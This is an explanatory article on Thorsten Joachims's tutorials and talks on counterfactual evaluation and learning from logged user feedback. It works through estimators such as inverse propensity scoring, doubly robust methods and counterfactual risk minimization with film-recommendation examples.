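# Thorsten Joachims's tutorials and talks on counterfactual evaluation and learning

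## What Joachims taught, where, and the problem behind it

Thorsten Joachims is a professor of computer science and information science at Cornell University who works on machine learning for search and recommendation. Since 2016 he has given conference tutorials and invited talks on how to test and train search engines, recommenders and advertising systems using records of how people used earlier versions. Researchers call the testing off-policy or counterfactual evaluation, and the training off-policy or counterfactual learning.

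### What the records leave out

A system that shows someone a film, an ad or a page of search results can record the response, but not how the same person would have responded to something else. *Recommendations as treatments*, a 2021 paper by Joachims, London and colleagues, compares recommending a film to giving a medical treatment. It opens with a scene from the television drama *House* in which a doctor admits an underfed baby to hospital. The doctor finds out how the baby does there, but nobody finds out how she would have done at home.

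A dull film does little harm, but according to the article, many small recommendations add up, and the same techniques now inform decisions in criminal justice, government benefits and university admissions. The stakes hardly affect the statistics. A recommender can be easier to study than a doctor's choice of treatment, because the doctor's reasons may be missing from the chart, whereas a recommender that picks at random with known odds can record those odds.

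An example adapted from the same article, with invented numbers, introduces the vocabulary. A streaming service suggests one film whenever a subscriber logs in. The *context*, $x$, is the information the service has at that moment, such as who she is, what she has watched, and the time of day. The *action*, $a$, is the film it suggests. The *reward*, $r$, is the measured response, which is 1 if she watches to the end and 0 if she does not. A *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule that gives every film a probability in every context. The *logging policy*, $\pi_0$, is the policy the service was using when it collected its records.

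For subscribers who love Scandinavian thrillers, the logging policy suggests an *Avengers* film with probability 0.9 and *Midsommar*, a horror film set in Sweden, with probability 0.1. A record's *propensity* is the probability with which the logging policy chose the film in it, here 0.9 or 0.1. After 1,000 logins, the service has 900 records of *Avengers* suggestions and 100 of *Midsommar* suggestions. Subscribers finished the film in 360 of the *Avengers* records and 60 of the *Midsommar* records. No record shows whether the subscriber would have finished the other film. Such data are called *bandit feedback*, after the gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") who learns only what the machine she plays pays out.

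The log holds six times as many completed viewings of *Avengers*. A designer who goes by that count will push *Avengers* harder still, although *Midsommar* did better each time the service suggested it, 60% against 40%. Joachims and colleagues describe this as a rich-get-richer effect. What the designer really wants to know is a policy's average reward,

$$U(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\,[\,r(x,a)\,],$$

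the average over the contexts that turn up and over the films that $\pi$ would pick in each. For the thriller lovers the logging policy earns 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. A *target policy* (the new one under study) that swapped the two probabilities would earn 0.58. The sum is easy because there are two films and one kind of subscriber. A real service may have thousands of films and hardly ever meet the same context twice, so it cannot simply fill in a table of completion rates. And if the logging policy had never suggested *Midsommar*, no arithmetic on the log could have recovered the 60%.

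The direct way to learn $U(\pi)$ is an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns users to the old policy or the new one and compares average rewards. This is the web industry's version of a randomised trial, and Joachims and his co-authors accept it as the gold standard, but it is slow and expensive. Engineers have to build the new policy to production quality before anyone knows whether it is any good, the test runs for days or weeks, and real users are exposed to the new policy even if it is bad. Off-policy evaluation estimates the same quantity from old records, so it is also called offline A/B testing.

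### 2013–2015: the user as somebody who chooses

Joachims's talks before 2016 dealt with a different problem in the same kind of data. In September 2013 he gave one of five plenary keynotes at ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference, in Prague. In the abstract of *Learning with Humans in the Loop*, he calls for learning algorithms that account for how people behave, what motivates them and how they judge performance, so that the user is no longer a "labeling subroutine".

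In ordinary supervised learning, a person labels a picture "cat" and the algorithm treats the label as true. A click is a poor substitute for such a label. Somebody who clicks the second search result has picked the most promising of the few results she read, for her own purpose and without wanting to spend much time on it. Her click is evidence that she preferred that result to the others she read, but only weak evidence that the page is good. Joachims had already addressed this problem in a 2011 workshop talk on learning from implicit feedback, which VideoLectures published as *Online Learning with Implicit User Preferences* (2012). In the 2013 keynote, he proposed building models of choice from microeconomics into the learning process.

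The next year, he took the argument to language processing researchers in Doha. ACL's *EMNLP 2014* (2014), the conference announcement, lists him as one of two invited keynote speakers. In his talk, *Learning from Rational Behavior*, Joachims (2014) added that whoever builds such a system chooses the interaction as well as the algorithm, and can design the interaction so that people's choices carry more information. He promised systems with provable guarantees that also hold up in practice. A footnote to the word "Rational" reads, "Restrictions apply. Some modeling is required." The footnote is a joke, but it makes a real concession, because a guarantee derived from a model of the user is only about as reliable as the model.

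The 2015 web search and data mining conference, WSDM, in Shanghai, had three keynotes, according to the call for participation that Savage (2015) forwarded to a mailing list. Joachims gave one of them, recorded in the proceedings as *Learning from User Interactions* (Joachims, 2015). The same call lists a tutorial by Lihong Li on offline evaluation, the subject Joachims would teach a year later under another name. Joachims (2015) also gave a talk at Microsoft's Computing in the 21st Century event that year, reusing the "Rational Behavior" title. He sharpened the wording slightly, saying the new models would no longer "misrepresent" the user as a labeling subroutine, instead of "reduce", the verb used in 2013.

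### The SIGIR 2016 tutorial and the talks that followed

In July 2016, Joachims and Adith Swaminathan, his co-author on several of the methods, taught a tutorial in Pisa at SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval (the study of search). In the abstract of *Counterfactual Evaluation and Learning for Search, Recommendation and Ad Placement* (Joachims and Swaminathan, 2016), they ask whether one can get the results of an A/B test without putting the new system in front of users, and whether one can train a system to do well on the measures an A/B test uses, such as clicks, without subjecting users to an algorithm that experiments on them as it learns. Their approach to both problems was to use logs of past interactions.

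It also aimed to unify how causal inference, information retrieval and machine learning viewed this problem. The reading list includes Rosenbaum and Rubin's 1983 causal inference paper on the propensity score, which concerns studies where nobody assigned the treatments at random. The information retrieval papers cover how to estimate the quality of a ranking when assessors have judged only a sample of the documents. The machine learning entries include work on news recommendation, computational advertising, and learning from the logs of a system that explored. Although the fields use very different vocabularies, in each case the researcher sees only a selected part of the outcomes and can correct for the selection if the selection probabilities are available.

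Joachims is an author of three of the 25 entries on the list. John Langford, a machine learning researcher, is an author of eight, and Lihong Li of seven. The abstract fairly describes the tutorial as a summary of an "emerging body of methods", because Joachims and Swaminathan contributed to the field but most of the work they assigned was by other people.

In a talk at Microsoft, *Counterfactual Evaluation and Learning from Logged User Feedback*, Swaminathan named the two pieces of joint research closest to the tutorial, one on evaluating recommenders from biased ratings and one on a training method called counterfactual risk minimization. In another set of slides, *Building Recommenders and Search Engines by Re-using User Feedback*, Swaminathan explained the underlying problem with Abraham Wald's wartime question of where to add armour to aircraft. The bullet holes on returning planes show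 where a plane can be hit and still return, but the data leave out the planes that didn't return, which would show where armour is needed.

Joachims then took the subject to audiences closer to industry. In August 2017, he gave the talk *Learning from Logged Interventions* (Joachims, 2017) at KDD, a large data mining conference. He described every ad, ranking or recommendation as an intervention whose effect the system can observe. According to the abstract (VideoLectures, 2017), logged feedback covers only the intervention that the system chose, whereas supervised learning has the correct answer for every example. The abstract also distinguishes the talk's subject, batch learning from logged bandit feedback, from online bandit algorithms, which must control the experiment as it runs. Batch learning needs no such control because the data already exist. This explains much of its commercial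 appeal, since companies accumulate such logs at little cost.

On 8 November 2017 he spoke in Paris at a workshop run by Criteo, an advertising company. Criteo AI Lab's *Talks from the 3rd ML in the Real World Workshop* (2018) reports that he covered training deep neural networks on logged feedback, with applications ranging from recognising objects in images to placing ads. A year later he spoke on "Unbiased Learning from Biased User Feedback" at the AI Summit of re:Invent, Amazon's cloud computing conference. The accompanying podcast episode, TWIML's *Unbiased Learning from Biased User Feedback with Thorsten Joachims* (2018), covered biases in recommender systems and the kind of logging policy a company needs for its records to be useful later.

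### The tutorials with Yuta Saito

Joachims gave the next tutorial five years after Pisa, at the recommender systems conference RecSys, with his doctoral student Yuta Saito. Saito and Joachims (2021) write in *Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender Systems* that they offered a new tutorial because theory had grown quickly in the interval and applying it to real systems was still not straightforward. Much of their outline therefore lists ways in which practice differs from the one-film example. The action may be a whole ranking or a continuous quantity, and the logging policy may never have tried some actions. The records may come from several logging policies, or from a population that has since changed. A separate part covered fairness and diversity in markets where the suppliers of items also have interests. The tutorial also presented case studies and introduced Open Bandit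 Pipeline, an open-source Python package for running the methods.

The two gave the tutorial again at KDD in Washington on the morning of 14 August 2022. Their schedule (Joachims and Saito, 2022) divides the three hours, including a ten-minute break, as follows.

| Part | Presenter | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to off-policy evaluation and learning | Joachims | 30 |
| Controlling bias and variance | Saito | 35 |
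| Recent advances in evaluation | Saito | 45 |
| Off-policy learning | Joachims | 40 |
| Implementations | Saito | 15 |
| Conclusions | Both | 5 |

Joachims taught the foundations and the training of policies for 70 minutes, and Saito taught the refined estimators, the newer research and the software for 95. The emphasis had also changed since 2021. That year's list of learning outcomes gave fairness of exposure, meaning how fairly a ranking divides users' attention among items, as its example of a practical challenge. In 2022 the examples were large numbers of possible actions and tuning the estimators' settings, which are problems people face when trying to run the methods.

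### From the user's choices to the system's own

In Joachims's talks from 2013 to 2015, the problem was that users' clicks reflect their motives and habits, while a naive algorithm treats the clicks as plain labels. From 2016 on, the problem was mainly that a system's logs over-represent whatever the old policy favoured. The system's choices are in one respect easier to correct for than a user's, because the correction uses the probabilities with which the system acted, and an operator who plans ahead can log those exactly. Correcting for a user's choices requires a model of the user, which may be wrong.

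The change was less abrupt than the titles suggest. Swaminathan and Joachims published counterfactual risk minimization in 2015, the year of the Shanghai keynote, so the research on logs overlapped with the talks on rational users. Models of the user were also needed again when the action was a ranking, because people look more at the top of a list than at the bottom, so they click there more. Correcting for this position bias requires knowing how likely a person was to look at each position.

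Joachims argued throughout that ordinary supervised learning is the wrong template for this kind of data. By 2021 he and his co-authors had extended the objection to the whole field, writing that recommendation is "primarily about acting—not prediction". They argue that a model can predict clicks accurately on the logged items and still recommend badly, because the log under-represents the items that a better policy would have shown. They still consider a policy built on predicted rewards a reasonable alternative where propensity-based methods give unstable estimates. Their thesis is best read as a claim about the goal, which is to choose the action that does best, and it leaves open how much prediction helps to reach it. The organisers of the CONSEQUENCES workshop at RecSys 2024 wrote of "a growing consensus" that recommendation is a decision-making problem, but they had founded the workshop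 on that idea, so their statement is better evidence of an active community than of general agreement.

### Steerable systems, 2024–2026

The reward in the film example is one viewing. A service might raise completion rates this month with films that leave subscribers bored by the end of the year, and records of single suggestions would not show this. According to the 2021 article, feedback of this kind "can be rather myopic", and Joachims's most recent talks start from this problem. In *Designing AI Systems with Steerable Long-Term Dynamics*, an undated seminar for Microsoft Research and the Indian Institute of Science, he warned that training on people's choices may improve short-term engagement but not the platform's long-term sustainability. He proposed giving operators additional controls that act on the whole platform rather than on individual recommendations.

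He gave a plenary keynote on a related theme, "Towards Steerable AI Systems", at SIGIR (2024) on 16 July. The abstract in SIGIR's *Keynotes* (2024) calls for models that reason about goals at several time scales, so that a designer can soundly trade short-term measures against long-term ones. Its examples range from search ranking to writing assistance. He gave a talk with the same title that October at the CONSEQUENCES workshop in Bari, whose list of *invited speakers* has the same abstract. Imad Aouali, a researcher in the audience, told Criteo (2024) that one of the talk's three main ideas was to apply what researchers had learned from interactive systems to generative AI.

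In February 2026 Joachims gave a 45-minute keynote called "Towards Steerable GenAI for Recommendation" at GenAI4SM, a workshop on streaming media in Boise, Idaho. According to the abstract in GenAI4SM's *Speakers*, it covered user profiles written in ordinary language, algorithms for optimising them, and again the trade-off between short-term and long-term objectives. The biography beside the abstract lists counterfactual and causal inference as past research, while his 2024 SIGIR biography still listed it as current.

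## Estimating a new system's performance from old records

Suppose a streaming service has two films. Its logging policy shows film A on 80% of visits and film B on 20%, and the target policy would reverse these shares. Viewers finish A 10% of the time and B 30% of the time, and each completion counts as a reward of 1. If 1,000 visits match these percentages exactly, the log has 800 showings of A with 80 completions and 200 showings of B with 60. The average reward in the log is 140/1,000 = 0.14, which is the logging policy's average. The target policy's would be 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26.

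A real service could not fill in a table of completion rates, but the methods below reach 0.26 without one. The steps, in order, are to randomise the logging policy, record the propensities, choose an estimator, check the weights and report the uncertainty.

### Randomising and recording

A policy that always shows its top-scoring film produces no evidence about the others, so the service has to choose partly at random and accept that some users will get worse suggestions. A company that runs a bandit algorithm, which tries out options as it learns, already has this randomness. But Joachims and colleagues note in their 2021 article that such algorithms usually settle on one option, so the operator has to stop the updating at some point or keep a little exploration permanently.

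Swaminathan's slide on the next step said "Just log propensities!", meaning that the software should save the probability of each choice when it makes it, along with the context and the action. This is easy for a policy that draws from a list of scores. It is harder for some versions of Thompson sampling, a bandit method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, because calculating that probability takes a lot of computation. Engineers can approximate it by simulation, but this risks biasing every later estimate.

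*Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016), which Joachims co-wrote, describes a carefully recorded log from the advertising company Criteo. Criteo's system filled each banner ad by drawing products one after another, with probabilities proportional to their scores, and multiplied those probabilities to get the propensity of the whole banner. Criteo kept the policy and the product features the same throughout the data collection.

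### Four estimators

The *direct method* fits a model $\hat r(x,a)$ that predicts the reward of any action in any context, then averages the predictions under the target policy:

$$\hat U_{\text{DM}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a|x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a).$$

If the model correctly predicts 10% for A but wrongly predicts 20% for B, the estimate is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.18. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) explains why this kind of error is common. Analysts usually fit the model without knowing the target policy, so its predictions may be accurate for actions the policy rarely takes and poor for those the policy takes often.

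*Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) needs no model of the reward. It multiplies each recorded reward by an importance weight, the target policy's probability for the recorded action divided by its propensity:

$$\hat U_{\text{IPS}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i|x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i|x_i)}.$$

Showings of A get the weight 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and showings of B get 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimate is (80 × 0.25 + 60 × 4)/1,000 = 0.26. It comes out right on average because the propensity cancels:

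$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)}\,r(x,a)\right]=\sum_a \pi_0(a|x)\,\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)}\,r(x,a)$$
$$=\sum_a \pi(a|x)\,r(x,a).$$

Averaging over contexts gives $U(\pi)$. The cancellation requires $\pi_0(a|x)>0$ wherever $\pi(a|x)>0$, which means that every action the target policy might take must have had some chance of appearing in the log.

Being right on average is no protection against an unlucky log. Suppose chance yields 750 showings of A and 250 of B, with completion rates still at 10% and 30%. IPS now gives (75 × 0.25 + 75 × 4)/1,000 = 0.319. The extra showings of B have pushed the average weight up to about 1.19, when it should be 1. *Self-normalised IPS* divides by that average:

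$$\hat U_{\text{SNIPS}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The result is 0.268. The division introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows, and usually makes the estimate much steadier.

The *doubly robust estimator* starts from the direct method and uses IPS only to correct the model's mistakes:

$$\hat U_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a|x_i)\hat r(x_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

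On the original log, the faulty model predicts 40 completions from 200 showings of B, but the log has 60. The 20 missing completions, each with weight 4, add 80/1,000 = 0.08 to the model's estimate of 0.18, which brings it back to 0.26. If the propensities are right, this correction cancels the model's error on average. If the model is right, the differences $r_i-\hat r$ average out to zero whatever the weights. The corrected estimate is therefore right on average if either the propensities or the model is right. This argument assumes that the analyst fits the model on separate data, for instance by splitting the log in half, because a model fitted to the same records will partly have fitted their noise.

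| Estimate of the target policy (true value 0.26) | 800 A, 200 B | 750 A, 250 B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Direct method, B wrongly at 20% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IPS | 0.26 | 0.319 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 0.26 | 0.268 |
| Doubly robust, same faulty model | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Joachims and Saito taught these estimators in roughly this order in 2022. Joachims used the direct method and IPS to introduce the trade-off between bias (being wrong on average) and variance (how much the estimate changes from one log to another). Saito then presented self-normalised IPS, the doubly robust estimator and later refinements as ways to improve that trade-off.

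### Checking the weights

Putting $r=1$ into the two lines above shows that the average weight should be close to 1 for any target policy. A second check asks how many records are really contributing. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, a study of ad ranking at Meta, use the standard formula for the *effective sample size*,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

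The original film log has an effective sample size of 1,000²/3,250, or about 308. Its 1,000 records are roughly as informative as 308 equally weighted ones, because most of the evidence about the new policy comes from the 200 showings of B.

An analyst needs both checks. If the service never showed B, every record is a showing of A with a weight of 0.2, so the weights are even and the effective sample size is the full 1,000. The IPS estimate is 0.02, which is too low by 0.8 × 0.3, the part of the target policy's reward that comes from B. Only the average weight, which is 0.2 instead of about 1, reveals the problem. Self-normalising is worse in one respect, because its estimate of 0.10 looks plausible but is just A's completion rate.

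Tiny propensities also tend to produce estimates that are too low, although IPS remains unbiased. If the service showed B once in 1,000 visits on average, each showing would have a weight of 800. About three logs in four would contain no completed viewing of B and give an estimate of 0.02. Most of the others would contain one and give 0.82. The average over all possible logs is still 0.26, but an analyst with only one log would most likely get 0.02.

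Lefortier and colleagues found this pattern in the Criteo data when they estimated the performance of a policy that filled banners uniformly at random. The average weight was 0.98 for banners with one product but 0.37 for banners with five, with a 99% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.49. The expected value is 1, which lies outside that interval. The largest inverse propensity among the five-product banners was about two trillion, in a log of about 26 million impressions. The IPS estimate of the random policy's click rate was 0.59%, while the self-normalised IPS estimate was 1.57%, which would have made random choice better than Criteo's own policy at 1.26%. They restricted their main comparisons to one-product banners.

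Filters that act after the policy has chosen are harder to spot. Most recommenders have a safeguard that blocks unsuitable items, and Joachims and colleagues warn in their 2021 article that it may cause bias that is difficult to measure. Suppose a filter replaces half the suggestions of B with A, while the software still records probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The log then has 900 showings of A and 100 of B, and IPS gives 0.14, although the new policy would earn 0.18 even with the filter in place. A filter that mostly removed A would push the estimate up instead. The remedy is to record the probability of the item that was actually shown, if it can be calculated.

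An average weight below 1 therefore suggests that actions the target policy favours are missing from the log or under-represented, and that IPS is probably too low. An average above 1 can come from chance, as in the 750/250 log, or from recorded propensities that are too small. If the software had recorded B's propensity as 0.1 instead of 0.2, the average weight would be 1.8 and IPS would give 0.50.

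### Clipping and reporting the uncertainty

The simplest way to limit large weights is to *clip* them, replacing any weight above a ceiling with the ceiling. The estimate then varies less from log to log. When rewards cannot be negative, it is also too low on average, because clipping lowers the contribution of actions the new policy would use more than the old one did. With a ceiling of 3 in the film example, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) falls from 0.030 to 0.022, but the estimate falls from 0.26 to 0.20, so clipping does more harm than good here. It helps when a few records have weights in the thousands. Malmir and colleagues, who clip the weights they use to fit a reward model, found in simulations that ceilings of 10, 20 and 100 gave nearly the same accuracy. A ceiling of 1 did best only where the old and new policies were similar.

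A standard error of 0.030 puts the 95% interval for IPS on the original log at roughly 0.20 to 0.32, which is enough to conclude that the new policy beats 0.14. An A/B test that gave the new policy 1,000 visits would have a standard error of 0.014, so the old records give a much less precise estimate than the same number of new ones. The interval also relies on the estimates following a bell curve, an assumption that can fail badly when a few weights dominate, as the Criteo figures show. An analyst should report the average weight, the effective sample size and any clipping beside the interval, because readers need them to judge it.

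### Rankings and large catalogues

There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to fill a page with ten ordered results from 100 candidates. A new ranking policy will almost never produce a page that is already in the log, and when it does, the weight will be enormous. This makes plain IPS unusable, and no estimator can do much better without an assumption about how the results on a page determine its reward.

Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation*, assume that the reward of a page, or *slate*, is a sum of contributions from its positions. Each contribution may depend on the context, the item and the position, but not on the other items. Nobody has to observe the contributions separately. Their *pseudoinverse estimator*, which takes its name from the matrix operation in the general formula, becomes simple when the logging policy fills each of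 $\ell$ positions independently. The weight of a page $s_i$ is then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\frac{\pi(s_{ij}|x_i)}{\pi_0(s_{ij}|x_i)}-\ell+1.$$

If a page has five positions and the ratio is 4 at each, IPS multiplies the ratios and gets 1,024, whereas this formula adds them, subtracts 4 and gets 16. With this formula, the number of records needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with the number of positions times the number of candidates, rather than exponentially with the number of positions as it does with IPS.

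On public search data, the new estimator beat a self-normalised version of IPS in all 40 combinations of policies, page sizes and measures of quality, though the direct method was often best on very small logs. On 22,000 records from a commercial search engine, covering 77 queries, the new estimator had consistently lower error than IPS, even though the two satisfaction measures did not fit the additive assumption. However, the target policy could choose only pages already in the log, so that the right answer was known, and this made the test easier than real use.

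The additive assumption fails whenever one good result makes the next one unnecessary. In the public data, the estimator was visibly biased for a measure with that property. McInerney, Brost and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions*, make the same objection to a simpler method that treats each position in isolation, and add that more data only increases confidence in the wrong answer. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Slate Bandit Policies via Optimizing Abstraction* (2024) calls such assumptions unrealistic and looks for an abstraction of the slate that would keep variance low without them.

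A large catalogue causes the same trouble when the service shows only one item. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, held a simulated log at 10,000 records and raised the number of actions from 10 to 5,000. The mean squared error of IPS grew more than 300-fold. Their answer is to weight a description of the item, called an *embedding*, in place of the item itself:

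$$\hat U_{\text{MIPS}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i r_i,\qquad v_i=\frac{g_{\pi}(e_i;x_i)}{g_{\pi_0}(e_i;x_i)},$$

where $g_{\pi}(e;x)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ shows something with description $e$ in context $x$. Suppose the logging policy spread 20% of its suggestions evenly over 100 horror films, and the target policy would show one of them 80% of the time. The ordinary weight for that film is 0.8/0.002 = 400. The weight for the genre is 4, and every horror film in the log now counts as evidence. This also rescues films that the log never contains, so long as it has others of the same description.

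The drawback is that this method assumes the film affects the reward only through its description. If the target policy picked that film because it is better than other horror films, the genre-level estimate will be too low. A richer description reduces this bias but brings back the large weights. Saito and Joachims found that leaving out some descriptive features can help, and in one simulation the estimate was most accurate with 4 of 20 missing. They then tested their method on 100,000 records from an online fashion shop with 240 items. With automatic feature selection, it beat IPS in about 80% of resampled logs, but without it, the method did about as well as IPS. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes descriptions from the inner layers of a trained reward model and reports better results than with hand-made ones.

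### Ratings that users chose to give

So far the system made the choices and could record its own odds. With film ratings, users decide what to rate, and mostly rate what they like. At the machine learning conference ICML in 2016, Tobias Schnabel with Joachims and colleagues presented *Recommendations as Treatments*, whose title the 2021 article reused. They wanted to know how well a set of predicted ratings matches everyone's true ratings, including those nobody gave. Their estimate is

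$$\hat R_{\text{IPS}}=\frac1N\sum_{(u,i)\text{ rated}}\frac{\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}},$$

where $N$ is the number of user–item pairs, $\delta_{u,i}$ is the prediction error for user $u$ and item $i$, and $P_{u,i}$ is the probability that the user rated the item. Every pair counts equally, so 1 replaces the target policy's probability on top.

To check this against a known answer, they used a model to fill in all the missing ratings in MovieLens, a public collection with 944 users and 1,683 films, and then revealed about 5% of the ratings. Each star below four divided a rating's chance of being revealed by four. One set of predictions changed some one-star ratings to fives, and another changed the same number of four-star ratings to fives. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026, respectively. The plain average over revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions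 look better. The IPS estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors.

Real data requires estimating the propensities. Joachims and colleagues used two datasets in which users had also rated randomly picked items, which gives a fair test. The Yahoo dataset has over 300,000 ratings of songs that 15,400 users chose themselves, plus ratings of ten random songs by each of 5,400 of those users. For the Coat dataset, they asked 290 online workers to find the coat they most wanted in a shop of 300, then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. The researchers trained a standard rating predictor with and without dividing each error by its estimated propensity.

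| Error on randomly chosen items | Yahoo, squared | Yahoo, absolute | Coat, squared | Coat, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.891 | 1.154 | 1.202 | 0.920 |
| Propensity-weighted training | 0.989 | 0.810 | 1.093 | 0.860 |

The weighted method cut squared error by 48% on Yahoo, but it used data the ordinary method never saw. It estimated propensities from how often each star rating appears among self-chosen ratings and among a 5% sample of the random ratings. On Coat, it could estimate them only from facts about the person and the coat, such as age group and colour, and squared error fell by 9%. The Coat approach also assumes that, once those facts are known, liking a coat does not affect whether someone rates it, which is doubtful for people who have just been shopping for a favourite. Still, the propensities need not be perfect, since even poor estimates never did worse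 than ignoring the selection in the MovieLens simulations.

### Logs without propensities

In small-scale tests for *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR*, Raja and Vats (2025) confirmed the textbook account that self-normalised IPS varies less than IPS. They used simulated clicks and MovieLens data with simulated exposure.

Malmir and colleagues take on a harder case at Meta, where there is no propensity to log because an ad passes through auctions, audience targeting and business rules after the ranking model has scored it. They work out which ad each candidate policy would have picked in the logged contexts, and train a classifier to tell which policy a pairing of user and ad came from. The weight is the ratio of the classifier's probabilities, so a pairing with a probability of 0.6 for the candidate and 0.2 for the logging policy gets a weight of 3. They use these weights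 to make a reward model more accurate on the ads the candidates would show, and then in a doubly robust correction.

In simulations where the effective sample size was below 40% of the log, the combined method picked the best candidate in 90% of trials and IPS did so in 60%. The film log, at 31%, would fall below that threshold. IPS also had to use the classifier's weights, so this is weak evidence about how it performs with properly logged propensities. In a test on production traffic, an A/B test provided the true click rates of five candidates. The weighted reward model, used alone, picked the best one 40% of the time, compared with 24% for IPS and 20% for guessing. The top two candidates were so close that their order flipped in 24 of 50 samples, and Malmir and colleagues concluded that only an A/B test could separate them.

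They also propose a rule for when to run one. For each candidate, the analyst estimates the share of its ads that the log barely covers. If twice the largest share is less than the loss in click probability that the company will tolerate, the company can trust the offline choice. The rule holds only for very large logs, and it looks far too cautious to be useful yet. Even in the simulations with the best overlap, the average share was about 12%, which implies a possible loss of at least 0.24 in click probability. The actual loss from the combined method's choices was close to zero.

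## Training a new policy from records and clicks

The IPS estimator can score thousands of new policies, so an obvious way to train a system is to search a large family of policies for the one with the highest estimate. But the search favors policies whose estimates are high by chance, so the highest estimate is biased upward even when each estimate is unbiased on its own. Suppose a company has one cautious candidate, close to the logging policy, with a true average reward of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.01. It also has 100 bold candidates that rely on rarely logged actions, each with a true average of 0.14 and a standard error of 0.06. If the chance errors are independent, the highest estimate among the bold candidates will typically be about 0.29, and the search will pick that candidate over the better, cautious one.

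### Penalising uncertain estimates

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, proposed choosing the policy with the best guarantee instead of the best estimate. They work with losses, but the idea is the same for rewards between 0 and 1. Clip the importance weights at a ceiling $M$, so that each record contributes $u_i = r_i\min\{M, w_i\}$, and call the average contribution $\hat U^M(\pi)$. With at least 16 records, the following holds for every policy in the family at once, with probability at least $1-\gamma$:

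$$U(\pi)\;\ge\;\hat U^{M}(\pi)-\sqrt{\frac{18\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)\,Q}{n}}-\frac{15\,M\,Q}{n-1}.$$

Here $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)$ is the sample variance of the $u_i$, and $Q=\log(10N/\gamma)$, where $N$ measures how many meaningfully different policies the family contains. The last term is the same for every policy, so only the first two matter for choosing between them. That gives the training objective of *counterfactual risk minimization* (CRM):

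$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\left\{\hat U^{M}(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)}{n}}\right\}.$$

The square root is the standard error. With $\lambda=3$, the cautious candidate above scores 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17 and the lucky bold one scores 0.29 − 0.18 = 0.11, so the cautious one wins.

The bound justifies the form of the penalty much better than its size. For the film log of the previous section, with 1,000 records, $M=4$ and $\gamma=0.05$, the guaranteed reward is about −0.35, even if the family holds only one policy. This guarantee is uninformative, because a completion rate can't be negative. In practice, Swaminathan and Joachims choose $\lambda$ and $M$ by checking the trained policies on held-out records.

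*Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* credits the two with coining the name. In their 2021 article, Joachims and colleagues use the name more loosely, for any search that maximises a counterfactual estimate, and treat the variance penalty as an optional improvement.

### POEM and its tests

POEM, short for Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models, applies this objective to policies of the form

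$$\pi_\theta(a|x)=\frac{\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(x,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(x,a'))},$$

where $\phi(x,a)$ is a list of features describing the context and action together, and $\theta$ holds the numbers to be learned. The difficulty is computational. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train on large datasets, adjusts $\theta$ after looking at a few records, but a standard deviation depends on all the records together. At the start of each pass through the data, POEM therefore replaces the standard deviation with an upper bound of the form $A\sum u_i+B\sum u_i^2+C$, which equals it at the current $\theta$. A sum can be processed a few records at a time. After the pass, POEM recomputes the constants and repeats. This procedure finds a local optimum, which may not be the best policy in the family.

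To test it, Swaminathan and Joachims turned labelled datasets into bandit feedback. One dataset was a collection of Reuters news articles, each labelled with any number of four top-level categories. They trained a weak classifier on 5% of the 23,149 training articles and used it as the logging policy. They ran it through the training set four times, drawing a set of labels at random for each article, and the log recorded how many of those labels were wrong but not which ones. They tested the learned policies on 781,265 other articles. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per example over ten runs for this dataset and three others.

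| | Scene (6 labels) | Yeast (14) | TMC (22) | Reuters (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| IPS, no variance penalty | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| POEM | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| Classifier given all the correct labels | 0.659 | 2.822 | 1.189 | 0.222 |

Learning from the log cut the Reuters errors by more than a third, but almost all of that reduction came from IPS. The penalty made a statistically significant difference on every dataset, but the difference was large only on TMC, where 22 labels allow about four million combinations. A classifier given the correct labels (last row) made a quarter as many errors on Reuters as POEM did, which shows how much information is lost with bandit feedback.

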